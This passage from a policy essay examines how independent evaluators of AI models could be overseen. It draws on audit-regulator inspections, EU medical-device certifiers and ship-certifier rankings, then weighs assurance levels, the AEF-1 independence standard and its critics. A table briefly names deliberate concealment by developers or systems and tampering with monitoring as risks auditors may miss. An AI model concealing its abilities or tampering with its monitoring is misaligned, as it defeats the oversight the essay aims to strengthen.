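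In *The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality*, Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia (2011) examined abnormal accruals at companies audited by the largest American firms. Abnormal accruals are the part of a company's profit that is neither cash nor explained by its normal business, and high levels can be a sign that managers are inflating profits. They fell in the year after the auditors' first inspection and again after the second. The inspections may not have caused the fall, because every large audit firm was inspected at around the same time and companies had other reasons to be careful after Enron.

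Investors also seem to have trusted company accounts more. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* used differences in when inspections began to affect companies, which depended on their auditors and financial years. Once the new regime covered a company, the market reacted more strongly to its earnings surprises, as one would expect if investors found the figures more believable.

*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that PCAOB reports could distinguish good auditors from bad ones, but found no evidence that peer reviewers' opinions could. In another version of the work, Zhang and Gunny report that among audit firms inspected every three years, those with seriously deficient reports had clients who were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. The accountants' institute still relies on peer review to police SOC 2 reports. AI evaluators who checked only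 one another would be copying peer review, the weaker system.

Inspections have drawbacks. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* found that, outside the Big Four, clients of audit firms inspected every year may get better audits but may also pay significantly higher fees. In interviews described in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, auditors also complained that many of the deficiencies inspectors report are really differences in professional judgement. That complaint would be stronger in AI, where evaluators have no equivalent of settled accounting standards. An inspector could also struggle to repeat an AI evaluator's work. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same prompt can produce different answers by chance, and that an update can change a system within a month.

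### Signs that the audit regulator has softened

Inspectors can become lenient too. George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, raises the possibility in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Inspectors found 26% of Big Four audits deficient in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and only 8% in 2025. EY's deficiency rate dropped from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

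Chance is a poor explanation for the low rate of deficient audits, since inspectors examined 256 audits, about 64 at each firm. Kramer calculates that the rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17% if its downward trend had continued. Even if the true rate had been 14%, the chance of finding so few deficient audits would have been less than 1%.

Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and sharply cut its budget. The new chair and his chief of staff used to work for EY, as did the SEC official who can rule on firms' objections to inspection findings. One law firm told auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge such findings. The board approved the four reports on different dates over nine weeks, approving EY's last. The previous year's four reports had all carried the same date.

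Kramer admits that inferring a whitewash is speculative, because the law keeps the process secret, but he thinks it even more speculative to assume that four firms improved so much at the same time without outside help. The audits may have improved, but the PCAOB, which published a study of the previous year's improvement, has not explained this one. Kramer could spot the break in the figures only because the law requires the PCAOB to publish its results. If a licensing body for AI evaluators announced only who had passed, outsiders would have no series of figures to question.

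### Medical-device certifiers after the PIP scandal

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices. National governments license these bodies, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that certifies its device. A certificate from any of them is valid across the EU, so a manufacturer that finds its local certifier too strict can try another country.

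The French company PIP had a certificate for its breast implants from TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, some 300,000 women worldwide had the implants.

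TÜV said that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, though they had to act once they had reason to suspect a problem. A certifier could therefore plausibly argue that it had met its legal duties even though it had missed a fraud that anyone checking the silicone purchases might have caught. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

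TÜV was a well-known firm, and other notified bodies may have been weaker. In 2012 reporters for the British Medical Journal and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an artificial hip whose design resembled one already withdrawn as dangerous. They found notified bodies willing to help it onto the market.

The EU first tightened supervision. From 2013, certifiers had to make unannounced visits to manufacturers, and experts from the European Commission and other countries joined national officials in assessing the certifiers. Some certifiers lost their licences or gave them up. A 2017 law then made every remaining certifier apply for a new licence under stricter rules. When the law took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 certifiers had a new licence, compared with more than 50 under the old system.

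By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new rules, but certifiers had issued only about 2,000 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Hospitals and doctors warned of shortages, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk of the device, to meet the new rules. The delay kept useful products on sale, but it also let devices that had passed only the older, looser checks stay on the market for years longer.

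The same could happen in frontier AI on a smaller scale. If a licensing body approved only two evaluators for six developers, the developers would compete for their time, and each would tell the government that the wait was letting China catch up. The government might then waive the requirement altogether. It could reduce the pressure by giving existing evaluators provisional licences and starting inspections with those whose clients pose the greatest risks.

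### How port inspectors rank ship certifiers

Ships need safety certificates from the country whose flag they fly. Many countries delegate the inspections to classification societies, private organisations that the shipowner chooses and pays. An owner who dislikes one society's demands can move to another. The leading societies have agreed that a ship changing society must complete any overdue repairs its old society ordered, so owners have less to gain by switching.

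Port authorities provide another check on classification societies. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982, port authorities in Europe and Canada share the results of their ship inspections and detain ships that are too dangerous to sail. If inspectors conclude that a classification society should have dealt with the defect that led to a detention, they count the detention against that society as well.

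The authorities publish a table that grades each society's performance over three years as high, medium, low or very low. They treat detentions for which the society is responsible in 2% of inspections as normal. For a society whose ships have had N inspections, the medium grade covers the range

0.02N ± [0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × N)]

The square root allows for luck, which matters more when there are few inspections. After 1,000 inspections, a society with 12 or fewer such detentions gets the high grade, while one with 28 or more falls below medium.

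The grades affect how often ships are inspected. A low-risk ship can go two or three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship gets one every five or six months. To count as low-risk, a ship needs a certificate from a highly graded society, among other things. Strict certification therefore saves the owner time and money, a benefit that New York's drivers could not get from a strict emissions test.

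Port authorities detained ships in about 9.5% of inspections in 2000 and about 4% in recent years. This decline can't be credited entirely to the grades. Europe also banned many older tankers and barred ships with repeated detentions after two oil tankers broke up off France and Spain, and in 2011 ports changed how they choose ships to inspect. Most of the large societies now get the high grade, so the table identifies the worst certifiers better than it ranks the best.

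This system counts defects, which are much more common than sinkings, and the inspectors don't work for the owner or the certifier. Outsiders could do much the same for AI agents by testing the ones each certifier has passed and publishing the failure rates.

Ranking evaluators of frontier models would take longer. Under the ports' formula, a classification society cannot earn the high grade until its ships have had about 180 inspections, even if inspectors never find fault with it. If each model counted as one inspection, an evaluator that certified 25 frontier models a year would need more than seven years to reach that number. A port-style ranking therefore suits certifiers of ordinary agents, because these certifiers may have hundreds of clients. It also would not cover a developer's internal controls.

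### AI Assurance Levels

Labels could at least show readers of a frontier evaluation how much work went into it. Brundage and colleagues proposed four such labels, called AI Assurance Levels, in January 2026. The table gives their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of several versions of one system, some internal documents and the company's word | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; any deliberate concealment |
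| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the insides of key systems, sampled logs, interviews, and repeats of some of the company's own tests | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, constant monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
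| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | New tricks unknown even to well-funded experts |

Suppose a level 1 audit reports no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A customer who knows the level will understand that the auditor spent perhaps three weeks on the question and accepted much of the company's information without checking it. The same finding from a level 3 audit would be much stronger evidence.

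The levels also limit how far a reader can generalise from one system to the whole company. An auditor may correctly conclude that a developer's main chatbot is well controlled while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. The developer may also give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind a finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer holds.

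A label showing the auditor's level can protect careful evaluators from the averaging that hurt them in the worked example, where 60 of 100 developers were safe. Suppose auditors at both levels pass 95% of safe developers, but level 1 auditors pass 40% of unsafe ones and level 2 auditors only 10%. A developer that passes a level 1 audit then has a 78% chance of being safe, compared with 93% for level 2, and readers who see only "audited" can't tell which figure applies.

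However, a level describes the auditor's access and methods and is little guide to their judgement. Two firms could both do level 2 work and interpret the same results differently. An auditor could also do level 1 work and call it level 2. If half the unsafe developers found such auditors while every safe developer got a genuine level 2 audit, a developer with a pass labelled "level 2" would have an 85% chance of being safe instead of 93%.

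Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their independence requirements become stricter at higher levels, with level 2 requiring waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and level 3 requiring someone other than the audited company to pay. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would gain from a larger market for audits, though they may not gain from being inspected themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

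### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, deals with independence more directly. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it in December 2025. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), AEF-1 covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. An evaluator fills in a checklist and publishes the answers with its findings.

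The developer under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor's shareholding in the evaluator, and say whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Readers can then see at least some of the ties between the evaluator and the developer without searching for them.

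The AI Evaluator Forum went further in September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier developers. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that these evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to customers' sensitive data. It also asks that they keep full editorial control and be able to speak directly to the board. Developers could redact the published findings only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, such as security and privacy. The letter says evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings, and they need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

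The Forum and the standard's first users are closely connected. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR staff helped write AEF-1, and both organisations were among the first to adopt it. Professions normally write their own early standards, but the writers have little reason to include rules that would disqualify them.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

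Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members are closely connected. He describes organisations that grew on donations from the effective altruism movement and whose staff move between them and AI companies. He published this in late November, and people involved in the project then pointed him to AEF-1. He responded on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which lists what he considers glaring loopholes in AEF-1.

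Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection is that AEF-1's question covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation, so it misses those who left last month or hope to start next month. Scientific journals commonly ask about the past few years, and one that he cites goes back 48 months. In METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate. He learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required, but another evaluator could leave out such talks and still answer correctly.

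Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not explicitly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would still allow the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's influence would also be more likely to make an evaluator harsh than lenient, although rivals who assessed each other's models through friendly firms might agree to be lenient.

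Bak-Coleman illustrates his points about donors and access with an invented example. A man co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who stays at the company, and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. He also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is harsh. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

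The Forum could ask evaluators to name their large funders and any stakes those funders hold in AI companies. Readers could then look more carefully at a favourable verdict from an evaluator whose funders hold such stakes. The stakes would not prove that the evaluator is lenient, since a funder may care more about safety than about the shares.

Dependence on future access is much harder to fix. Disclosing it doesn't help readers distinguish between evaluators, because every outsider who needs a developer's permission has the same reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic gave METR more access even though METR had criticised its risk reports, which is encouraging, but that was one developer's choice. An evaluator that lost access after criticising a developer might find it hard to prove that the criticism was the reason. Only a law, or a fund with the power to appoint evaluators, would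 stop developers from choosing which evaluators come back.

The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the December criticisms. In its September letter, it had already asked for evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts and for protection against retaliation, which overlaps with some of the criticisms, but it set no time limit for past employment. A defender of AEF-1 could point out that it is explicitly a minimum, and that few people understand frontier models well without having worked for a company that builds them.

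### Excluding, labelling or exposing a lenient evaluator

AEF-1 would do little about an evaluator that is sincerely too optimistic. Such an evaluator might have no shares, job offers or suspicious donors, and would then answer every question perfectly. The assurance levels would not reveal the problem either if the evaluator did all the work its level required. Inspectors who read its files might notice that it always explained away bad results, if they were willing to question its judgement. A ranking based on how certified systems later behave would reflect its mistakes whatever their cause, but would require many systems and several years.

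Even accurate public reports about a lenient evaluator may not be enough to stop it. BF Borgers gained clients despite its inspection results, and it stopped only when the SEC barred it. Public labels work best when somebody acts on them. Port authorities, for example, more often inspect ships that have weak certificates. An insurer could charge more to cover a model with a level 1 audit, or a bank could refuse to buy an agent whose certifier is badly ranked. The White House accord does not require a stated audit level, an AEF-1 checklist or inspection of the auditors.

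Exclusion works even if readers wouldn't notice a disclosed tie, but it may leave few evaluators. In the earlier example with four qualified evaluators, there was a 32% chance that at least one of six developers would have no eligible evaluator. If the rules also counted jobs held in the past four years, and this raised the chance of a disqualifying tie from 50% to 70%, the 32% would rise to 81%. Disclosure is better than exclusion for minor or old ties, at least until more people have learned the work. Exclusion is better for staff who are currently discussing a job with the developer, because the evaluator can assign somebody else.

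A single licensing body would also be an obvious target for pressure. It would need staff who understand frontier models, many of whom would come from the developers and evaluators it supervised. Under the medical-device rules, experts from other countries take part, and the ports' rankings combine inspections by many national authorities, so no one government can easily soften the results. American and British institutes could likewise inspect AI evaluators jointly, although both would still depend on developers for access.

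The most likely drawback of inspecting evaluators is box-ticking. If inspectors mainly punish missing documents, evaluators will spend money on documents, and a small firm with good testers may lose out to a large one that has better document templates. Procedures can also burden evaluators who work inside an AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) states that escorting and vetting them makes a review slower and more expensive, while too much company control over their notes could undermine their independence.

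An inspector could adapt the reporters' artificial hip test by giving several evaluators a model with a planted fault and seeing who finds it. This test would be harder to pass with paperwork. Suppose careful evaluators miss such a fault 10% of the time and lenient ones half the time. After five different models, 81% of the lenient evaluators would have missed at least two faults, compared with 8% of the careful ones. Evaluators couldn't be told which models had planted faults, because they would try unusually hard on those. For frontier models, the inspector would need a developer's help to build a convincing fake.
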